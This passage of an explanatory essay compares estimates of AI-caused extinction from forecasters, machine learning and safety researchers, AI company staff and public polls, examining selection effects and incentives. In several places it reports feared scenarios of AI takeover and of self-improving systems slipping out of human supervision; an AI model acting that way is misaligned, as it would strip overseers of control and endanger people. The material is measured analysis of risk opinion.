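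Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially when nobody could prove them wrong for decades. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long term. The second finding is stronger evidence, because misjudging colleagues' views after months of discussion is an error. The first can be explained without bias, since anyone who expects the danger to arrive after 2040 would make ordinary forecasts for 2024. Neither finding shows that the superforecasters were more willing to reconsider.

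Several participants blame the format. One, commenting on FRI's announcement, recalls that his team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. He often waited more than a week for their feedback, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. One pandemic forecast took him about 90 minutes. Another participant wanted to set up calls because he doubted that people could settle such complicated disagreements in comment threads. A third wondered whether putting superforecasters and experts on separate teams had encouraged tribal loyalty.

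McCluskey, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, also says that the debate covered too much ground. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. Many superforecasters he met thought recent progress in AI was another round of hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He clearly succeeded with only one person, who thought it was a mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey referred him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the man began to see the problem as solvable.

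The format probably made persuasion harder, but it can't fully explain why views converged so little. Karger said in his interview with Rodriguez that a later FRI project also produced very little convergence, even though participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk alone.

### The 2026 panel

FRI returned to the subject in the ninth wave of LEAP, a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. LEAP, like the XPT, includes both experts and superforecasters, but its experts are a broader group. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey of 58 superforecasters and 277 experts in August and September 2025. The experts included 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Fewer than a quarter were computer scientists, so as a group they are not machine learning researchers in the AI Impacts sense either.

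In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about the risk of catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is just a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these expert medians.

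| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the median LEAP expert's estimate of the risk by 2100 is slightly below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave without any assumption about progress. Assuming slow progress, it is almost the same as the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%. FRI surveyed different people in 2022 and 2026, so the lower estimates don't show that experts became less worried. A simpler explanation is that the XPT's AI experts were unusually worried.

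FRI's summary of the wave gives no expert median for AI catastrophe across all scenarios, so an overall figure depends on how likely each scenario is. LEAP also has a moderate scenario, between slow and rapid progress. Suppose an expert gives slow progress a 30% chance, moderate 50% and rapid 20%, and puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2%, 4% and 10% respectively. Her overall estimate is 0.3 × 2% + 0.5 × 4% + 0.2 × 10% = 4.6%. The weights and the 4% figure are invented, but any such average must lie between 2% and 10%.

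That range assumes that progress could not be slower than in the slow scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) argues that even LEAP's slow scenario has AI at or near human-level general ability by the end of 2030, which would have left respondents no option for slower progress. The objection matters a lot for LEAP's forecasts of AI progress but much less for its catastrophe estimates. The slow-progress figure is only 2%, so adding a slower scenario could lower the overall estimate by at most two percentage points.

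The experts attributed most of the difference between the two worlds to AI. With rapid progress, their median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, and the median expert assigned about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Dividing the 2% AI risk in the slow world by that share gives a total of about 7%, which leaves around 5% for other causes in both worlds. This is again rough arithmetic with medians, but it suggests that experts did not expect rapid AI progress to make the world much safer from other disasters. Some said in their written answers that AI is becoming so involved in every kind of risk that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

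FRI's summary gives no superforecaster median for catastrophe, but it gives one for a much smaller disaster. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the public was lower than both. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters are therefore willing to predict serious harm from AI, but the XPT found them far more sceptical than experts that such harm would escalate to mass death.

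The experts also disagree with one another. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and the rest to disagreement between experts, so a median of 10% does not represent a consensus.

### How old the 0.38% is

Superforecasters stopped updating their XPT forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. People still quote the 0.38% estimate as the superforecasters' view, although it is now almost four years old.

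When FRI contacted a few XPT forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, they mostly kept their estimates. Astral Codex Ten tried a rough correction to the XPT estimates based on Metaculus, a public forecasting site where the estimate for AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15% since the summer of 2022. A proportional increase would raise the XPT superforecasters' estimate for catastrophe from about 2% to 5%. But Metaculus users were already more worried than superforecasters in 2022, and the two groups may react differently to the same news.

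Superforecasters have since come to expect AI to be more important. In LEAP's first wave, the largest group of them (38%) thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the decade". By the eighth wave, the most common choice was "technology of the century", at 43%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Respondents weren't rating danger, so the shift can't be converted into a new extinction estimate, though a more important technology could also be more dangerous.

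The October 2022 figure is still the best available for superforecasters, as no newer extinction estimate from a broad group of them appears to exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's later *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports a median estimate of a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 from a group made up mainly of superforecasters. FRI chose those people because they were sceptical, so their median is weak evidence of what superforecasters in general think.

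## What do AI safety researchers estimate?

In the most recent survey of AI safety researchers, the median estimate was 25%, compared with 10% for machine learning researchers and 3% for the XPT's AI experts. The surveys of safety researchers are all small, and each asked about a different outcome. People tend to go into AI safety because they are already worried, so they would probably give high estimates even if the arguments for the danger were weak.

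### The 2026 Summit survey

The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only conference for leading figures in AI safety and related work, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. Estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people answered 70% or more.

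The question didn't mention AI, so respondents could count nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. One wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Most attendees probably had AI mainly in mind, but their median for AI alone can't be higher than 25%.

They also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if people as they exist today were gone. When the organisers asked where the field should direct more resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, while respondents leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into takeover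 by AI systems themselves.

A safety researcher who commented on the results gave a 35% chance of AI takeover within ten years. He mostly agreed with a colleague who thought extinction would follow about a quarter of takeovers, within 300 years. Multiplying the two gives an extinction risk of about 9%, so even among safety researchers, a takeover estimate can be four times the matching extinction estimate.

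Critics objected to how the organisers chose the attendees. One attributed the results to an "echo chamber", because the organisers invited people partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas and then circulated memos promoting those ideas. An organiser accepted that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but thought that many attendees had answered before reading the memos. Another critic said the summit might have underrepresented several schools of thought, including the campaign to pause AI development, whose supporters tend to be more worried than the average attendee, and academic machine learning, whose members are probably less worried. The choice of attendees could therefore have pushed the median in either direction.

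### Earlier surveys

In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an Astral Codex Ten post, reports that their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI was about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. The median was about 5% for the next 50 years, and about 25% for a world without a directed effort to prevent such a catastrophe. The survey's definition of existential catastrophe was much wider than human extinction. It included futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. The post also describes the result as a roughly 10% chance of human extinction, which is narrower than the survey's definition.

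Nine months later, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI, surveyed a similar population. He contacted about 117 people and received 44 replies (*"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger 2021). One question asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The other asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended.

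| Survey | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlier and colleagues, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Drastically worse future, too little safety research | 20% | 30% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Drastically worse future, AI not doing what was intended | 30% | 40% |
| Summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, by 2100 | 25% | 34% |

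Both of Bensinger's questions include outcomes in which nobody dies. One respondent pointed out that a future could be far better than the present and still fall drastically short of what was possible. Another answered 50% to the question about unintended behaviour, but was including worlds where nobody ever builds AI good enough to create the best possible future. The respondent said that a narrower reading, without those worlds, would lower the figure to about 15%.

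Carlier and colleagues' median in 2020 was a third of Bensinger's in 2021. It should have been higher, because they included deliberate misuse of AI and wars made worse by it, which Bensinger's question about unintended behaviour mostly leaves out. Differences between organisations partly explain the gap. MIRI staff gave a mean of about 80% on Bensinger's question, compared with about 21% for OpenAI staff, and MIRI supplied 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in his survey but only 1 of 43 in the earlier one. However, the 2021 median is still 26% when both MIRI staff and the people who named no employer are excluded.

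Bensinger suggests that knowing he considered the risk high may have influenced some respondents. The 2020 survey offered a fixed list of answers with far more choices below 10% than above 90%, which could have lowered its results. Whatever the cause, two surveys of overlapping groups within a year produced medians of 10% and 30%, so the Summit's 25% is only a rough measure of opinion in the field.

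Before running the survey, Bensinger overestimated how worried his colleagues in the field were. He predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim similar to his question about safety research, but only 11 of the 19 who qualified (58%) did.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger survey, of 272 experts, but it does not help to settle the number. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing one another's reasons. For 18 of 24 types of risk, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% if companies and governments carry on as they are. However, a million deaths or losses above $100 billion were enough for an outcome to count as catastrophic.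 That death threshold is roughly 800 times lower than FRI's, and the scale does not distinguish a disaster that barely reaches it from one that kills everyone. Even assuming practical countermeasures, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment above 10%, so these are plainly not extinction estimates.

### How selection could produce a high median

The Summit's median could arise solely because worried people are more likely to choose AI safety as a career. In the 2024 wave of the AI Impacts survey, 51% of machine learning researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Suppose only researchers in the 51% moved into AI safety, and none changed their minds afterwards. About half of them (26 out of every 51) would put the risk at 25% or more, so the new field's median would be about 25%.

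The close match is partly luck, because the two surveys asked different questions and a few Summit attendees answered below 10%. But it shows that even mild selection could explain the safety researchers' median of 25%. If they had started with the same spread of views as machine learning researchers, and the least worried half had stayed away, we would expect that median even if they had learned nothing since joining the field.

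Müller and Bostrom's survey of AI experts in the early 2010s found a similar gap. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, experts in speculative areas such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%.

Temperament may also affect who becomes a safety researcher. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports personality test results for about 125 alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They scored significantly higher than the general population on neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions such as anxiety. AE Studio suggests that this sensitivity may help draw people to the work. If so, some of the difference between safety researchers' estimates and other people's may come from how they react to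 uncertainty rather than what they know about AI.

Selection also affects the arguments. In a field that exists to reduce a danger, many people are employed to look for ways it could happen and few to look for reasons it won't. An open-minded newcomer who reads the field's work may therefore see a stronger case for the danger than a balanced search would have produced.

### The case for listening to specialists

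This kind of selection is a reason to discount AI safety researchers' estimates only if people joined the field for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence. Someone who changes career after studying the arguments carefully and finding them convincing has also been selected for a high estimate, but learned something about the risk first. Selection happens in other fields too. People who study pandemics for a living probably worried about pandemics more than average before they started, and few would ignore their views for that reason.

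The comparison with pandemics is imperfect, though, because pandemic researchers can learn from past outbreaks that their estimates are too high, while AI safety researchers have no past AI takeovers to check theirs against. An initial bias in their estimates could therefore last a whole career.

Safety researchers have on average spent more time on the question than other groups, but many have not spent long on it. Only about 40% of AE Studio's respondents had been in the field for at least two years, and most were under 30. AE Studio recruited almost all of them through two online forums, which may have attracted an unusual number of newcomers. The Summit's organisers invited leaders, so long experience is a better reason to take the Summit's estimates seriously than to trust the field as a whole.

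The more serious problem is that surveys of the field miss people who studied the arguments and rejected them. Imagine that 100 people spend a year on the question. Thirty conclude that the risk is about 25% and stay in the field, while 70 conclude that it is about 1% and go back to other work. A survey of the field would give a median of about 25%, although the median among all 100 was about 1%. If 90 had stayed and ten had left, the survey would represent informed opinion well. Nobody has counted the people who left, so nobody knows which case is closer to reality.

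The sceptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration, whose median estimate was 0.12%, offer some evidence about this missing group. They spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the worried participants. Long study evidently doesn't lead everyone to a high estimate, but selection affected the sceptics' low median as much as the Summit's high one.

### Separating selection from learning

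The same puzzle arises in philosophy, where about 70% of philosophers lean towards atheism but about 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion lean towards theism. Either studying the arguments for God convinces people, or believers are more likely to choose the subject. When Helen De Cruz asked specialists how their beliefs had changed, 17 (12.2%) reported going from religious belief to non-belief and 13 (9.4%) reported going the other way (quoted in Rasmussen, 2022, *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*). These changes nearly cancelled out, so most of the theists must have been theists before they began studying the subject. Rasmussen adds that most of the respondents were theists, so more of them could lose a religious belief than gain one.

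The 2020 survey came close to asking AI safety researchers the same question. It found that 69% of respondents had, since their first year in the field, lowered their estimate for one well-known scenario, in which a single hostile AI rapidly becomes powerful enough to take over the world. This is some evidence against the idea that working in AI safety makes people steadily more alarmed. But respondents may have come to think that a different disaster would happen first, which would leave their estimate of the total risk unchanged. Like De Cruz's survey, it also missed everyone who had changed their mind and left the field.

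Asking people for estimates before and after they hear the arguments avoids relying on their memory of earlier views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed 89 people before and after a talk by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and a discussion that included counterarguments. Of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The case for AI risk can persuade newcomers, at least in the short term. However, Soares co-wrote the paper, and some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with him.

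The estimates before the talk are more relevant to selection. Attendees who knew a lot about AI risk started with roughly the same estimates as those who knew little. This is evidence against the idea that familiarity steadily increases concern, but it is weak because everyone had chosen to attend. People who knew little may have come only if they were already worried, while better-informed people may have come out of professional interest, which could hide a link between knowledge and concern in the wider population.

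A better study would start with people outside the field and follow them for longer. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) used interviews with 97 AI researchers to look for signs of whether a conversation about alignment would still affect them months later. To test selection directly, an AI safety training programme with more suitable applicants than places could choose among them by lottery. It could survey all of them before the course and again several years later, including those who had left the field. Because chance would decide who got in, any later difference between those admitted and those turned away would be an effect of the training and what followed from it.

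If the estimates of those admitted did not rise, selection would better explain the field's high numbers. If they did rise, the cause could still be social pressure rather than evidence. AE Studio found that alignment researchers wrongly believed most of their colleagues expected human-level AI within five years, so a newcomer who adopted the apparent consensus could end up with a view that most of the field doesn't hold. The organisers of such a trial could check for this by also asking for forecasts about AI over the next year or two, which should become more accurate if participants had learned more about AI rather than just absorbed their colleagues' views.

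## What do the leaders and staff of frontier AI companies estimate?

No survey appears to have asked a representative sample of frontier company staff how likely AI is to cause extinction. Bensinger's 2021 survey included some OpenAI staff, but he contacted only people who worked on AI risk. The rest of the evidence is what individual leaders and employees have chosen to say in public, so this group has no median to compare with the 10% for machine learning researchers. These statements cover several outcomes, and most give no time frame.

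| Person | Position | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | Not stated |
| Elon Musk | Head of SpaceX, which develops AI models | About 20% | AI destroys humanity | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | More than 10% | Death of all humans | 10 years |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | Not stated |
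| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70%, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Extinction | 3 years |
| Paul Christiano | Board member, OpenAI Foundation | About 50%, if people build AI as fast as they can | AI takeover | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | Not stated |
| Alex Turner | Formerly Google DeepMind | 25% | "Doom", undefined | Not stated |
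| Geoffrey Hinton | Formerly Google | 10–20% | Extinction | Coming decades |

### Company leaders

Musk and Amodei gave estimates for different events, although journalists often quote them side by side. Musk's figure is for AI destroying humanity. Scribner gives it as around 20%, while Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, writes that Musk has put the chance "as high as 20%", which would make 20% the top of a range. Amodei's 10–25% is for a civilisational disaster that many people might survive. Ghaffary also quotes Amodei as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a phrase that is no more specific.

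Other leaders have issued warnings without giving a probability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that models are developing faster than people can anticipate and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on 6 September 2026 saying that the present moment "calls for extreme caution". According to the Financial Express, Pachocki thinks that no laboratory has solved aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling it at maximum speed indefinitely.

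In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him as strongly believing that a good future is possible, but probably only if the whole industry changes course. None of these warnings can be converted into a probability, because with everyone's life at stake, someone who put the risk at 1% might call for extreme caution as sincerely as someone who put it at 30%.

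Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of AMI Labs, is the best-known sceptic. According to Scribner, he considers any figure a wild guess but thinks AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The XPT superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Anyone who accepted both that figure and LeCun's comparison would put AI doom well below 4%, which could mean 1% or almost zero. LeCun sees a greater danger in a few organisations controlling AI, because it "will mediate all of our information diet" (quoted in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026).

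Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also rejects the high figures. According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he complained that Hinton's estimate of 10–20% is based on neither science nor research, and that it isn't scientific just because a scientist said it. This is a fair criticism of the number's precision, but it would apply equally to an estimate of 0.1%, so it gives no reason to think that the true risk is low.

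### The September 2026 controversy

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In posts viewed more than 100 million times, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI developers sincerely fear their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

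Coxon did not say how likely this was, and "could" is compatible with almost any probability above zero. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him telling CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. He feared a future system that improved itself faster than people could supervise it, and told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

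Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", an estimate that made headlines. It is more precise than most public estimates because it specifies both an outcome and a deadline. AI experts in the XPT gave extinction a 1.1% chance by 2050. Hubinger's estimate is more than nine times as high and covers less than half as many years.

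A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article misstated the period of Hubinger's estimate as "this decade", which would shorten it from ten years to about four, but the article itself had it right. The Financial Express notes that the figure was his own and not an official Anthropic forecast. He considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, that might emerge once AI systems start improving themselves.

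Anthropic declined to comment on the posts. In a risk assessment published in August, the company had called the risk of catastrophic harm from its models low, but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. That assessment is compatible with Hubinger's forecast, because it covered Anthropic's models at the time and the forecast was about what might exist within ten years.

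In the same week, Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term". Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* quotes him as also saying that "most people could die" if humanity permanently lost control of superintelligence. He expected this loss of control if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment. His remark about deaths is therefore conditional, and the death of "most people" would not be extinction.

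Christiano's 50% figure came two months later, in a series of public lectures. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) compares the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano hopes humanity will be more careful, but he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. His estimate can't be compared directly with Hubinger's, because it assumes a reckless pace and includes takeovers that people might survive.

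On 9 September, the presenter of the BBC's Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, whether he, too, would put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he answered that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody knows how to estimate it. He was calling someone else's figure reasonable, which is a weaker claim than making the estimate himself. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also called it "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%.

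The following month, Hinton told the *Guardian* that the chance of extinction over the coming decades was 10–20%. If both answers are taken literally, at least half of the risk over several decades falls within the first ten years. He may believe that, but he probably never meant the figures to support such calculations. He told the *Guardian* that he wanted only to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not to predict anything. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning.

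### Interviews with current and former staff

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, has published video interviews with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction, which he considered absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving compared humanity's odds to a coin toss. Others gave no figure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

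The interviews also help explain how someone can hold such views and still work at these companies. Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish, the only interviewee from Anthropic, had left the company because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

Palisade admits that its sample is not representative. SMARTmania reports that its staff approached people through their own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade has so far published only 12 of the 22 interviews it has recorded. It also broadly agrees with Coxon, so it may have found worried people easier to reach and more interesting to interview. The series helps explain why particular insiders are worried, but the number of the twelve who gave at least 10% is almost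 no evidence of what their colleagues think.

Other employees have resigned in protest without believing that extinction is likely or imminent. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over its contract with the US military, which he said lacked binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In an interview with Shapira, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, he put P(doom) at 25%, but he also thinks that technical alignment research is going better than expected. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit because he thought AI companies were not nearly careful enough. According to thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson is not especially worried about existential risk and objects to how the company handles more ordinary dangers.

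### Open letters

In 2023, many researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) names Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, among the signatories. Hinton also signed, as did the heads of OpenAI (Altman), Anthropic (Amodei) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis).

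The statement matters because it names extinction, whereas many executives talk vaguely about catastrophe. But it gives no probability or deadline, so even people with very low estimates could have signed it without contradicting themselves. The XPT superforecasters similarly favoured spending more on AI risk despite putting the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%.

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including some co-founders, signed a longer letter in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as CBS News reports. This is the best evidence that concern extends beyond a few outspoken people, but employees might want the ability to slow down because they worry about cyberattacks, mass unemployment or the concentration of power, not because they expect extinction.

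### Commercial reasons for alarm and reassurance

Many people suspect that company leaders exaggerate the danger to advertise their products. An AI system that could end humanity would have to be very powerful, which may attract investors. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the September messaging could be "PR and marketing", since both OpenAI and Anthropic were approaching public share listings. Ghaffary adds that warnings can help executives present themselves as the best people to manage the danger.

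Some people also suspect that large companies want regulation because it would hurt their competitors more. A company with billions in revenue can pay for audits and safety reports that a start-up could not afford. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes another theory, that the companies want a slowdown because they are spending enormous sums on a race none can win. An agreement to go slower would let each company spend less without falling behind.

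Anthropic's lobbying gives some evidence about these motives. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that the company circulated privately. Under the bill, the government could halt the training of a dangerous model only by persuading a court that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether even a credible 10% chance of extinction in the following year would be enough to get a court order, and any order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents.

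If Wiblin's account is accurate, the draft fits better with an ordinary commercial wish to avoid interference than with the theory that Anthropic is using fear to obtain heavy regulation that would crush smaller rivals. But it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's 10–25% estimate, because someone who saw that much danger would normally want the government to be able to stop it. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's leaders fear clumsy or politically motivated intervention more than their own mistakes.

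Companies and their employees also have strong reasons to play down the danger. Public fear could lead to a ban or a long pause, which would lower the value of the companies' shares. Lawyers for people harmed by an AI system could quote an executive's warning in court as proof that the company knew the risk. Employees who speak out may anger colleagues and lose their jobs. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that dismissed employees could lose lucrative payouts. In 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require them to get the company's permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to prevent such disclosures.

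Coxon says the pressure to reassure is the stronger one. According to him, many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, public statements understate what insiders believe. His claim is hard to check because it depends on private conversations.

The marketing explanation is most plausible for chief executives, who have to raise money and defend their company's reputation. It is much less plausible for Hubinger, who wrote that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one, which undermines the company's image as careful. Coxon gave up his job, and Hinton left Google so that he could discuss the risks freely. Former employees may still want attention for their new work, but they no longer gain from making their old employer look powerful.

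The sceptics have commercial interests too. Huang's company would sell fewer chips if governments slowed AI development, and LeCun has founded an AI company. In her Palisade interview, quoted by Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of what she said because the laboratory pays her. The same caution is sensible with anyone who has a financial interest in AI.

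People at AI companies could sincerely expect a disaster and still be wrong. Leaders' past predictions are better evidence of their judgement than their motives are.

### How typical the speakers are

Most of the employees who have given a figure work on making AI safe. Hubinger, Nanda, Irving, Turner and Christiano are all alignment researchers, so anything that might raise safety researchers' estimates applies to them too. Hardly any of the people who build products, run data centres or sell subscriptions at frontier companies have published an estimate. Coxon is unusual because he worked on making models more capable, but he gave no number.

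Insiders disagree about how widely their colleagues share these fears. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising highly capable AI, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If this is generally true, quotations from leaders overstate how worried the typical employee is. Coxon thinks the stakes are well understood at Anthropic but that many people at OpenAI have not taken them in. The blog post *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* is less favorable to Anthropic and reports encounters with many people there who see the problems as mundane and expect to muddle through.

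The public statements show that some insiders who understand the technology also talk about extinction, and that some people with access to unreleased systems put the risk at 10% or more. But we can't tell from them what share of staff agrees. If the companies employed 10,000 people in total and all 1,300 people who signed the July letter put the risk at 10% or more, the signatories would be 13% of the workforce, and the median estimate would depend on the other 87%.

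AIWI, an organisation that studies how AI employees raise concerns, has invited staff from six frontier companies to take an anonymous survey. It verifies that respondents work at these companies and says it will not rank the companies, so employees have no reason to make their own company look better. The survey is about concerns and disclosure, but a similar one could ask for extinction estimates. To produce a reliable median, its organisers would need to invite a random sample from every department and persuade people with no strong opinion to answer.

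## What does the general public estimate?

Pollsters have asked the public about extinction from AI many times since 2023. Some polls ask how worried people are, others ask them to rate its likelihood in words such as "somewhat likely", and a few ask for a probability. Only the probabilities can be compared with the 10% median for machine learning researchers. In the most detailed poll that asked for one, from June 2023, the median American put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 15%.

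### How worried people are

In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". About 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people. YouGov asked again later in 2025 and found that the share of concerned Americans had risen since March of that year.

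The word "concerned" is ambiguous, as the think tank Rethink Priorities pointed out in its April 2023 poll of 2,444 US adults. A respondent could mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that the thought makes them anxious. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could still be very concerned in the second sense.

Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves or society. It estimated that 72% of US adults worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were especially likely to worry, and this link was stronger than the one between worry and belief in extinction from AI. Most everyday worry is probably about things like jobs.

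Small changes in wording can make poll results sound much more alarming. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% of 1,509 US adults were concerned about "AI dominating humans" in the summer of 2025. People could survive domination, so this is a broader outcome than extinction. Respondents could also choose from three levels of concern but had only one option if they were unconcerned. In another poll, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned.

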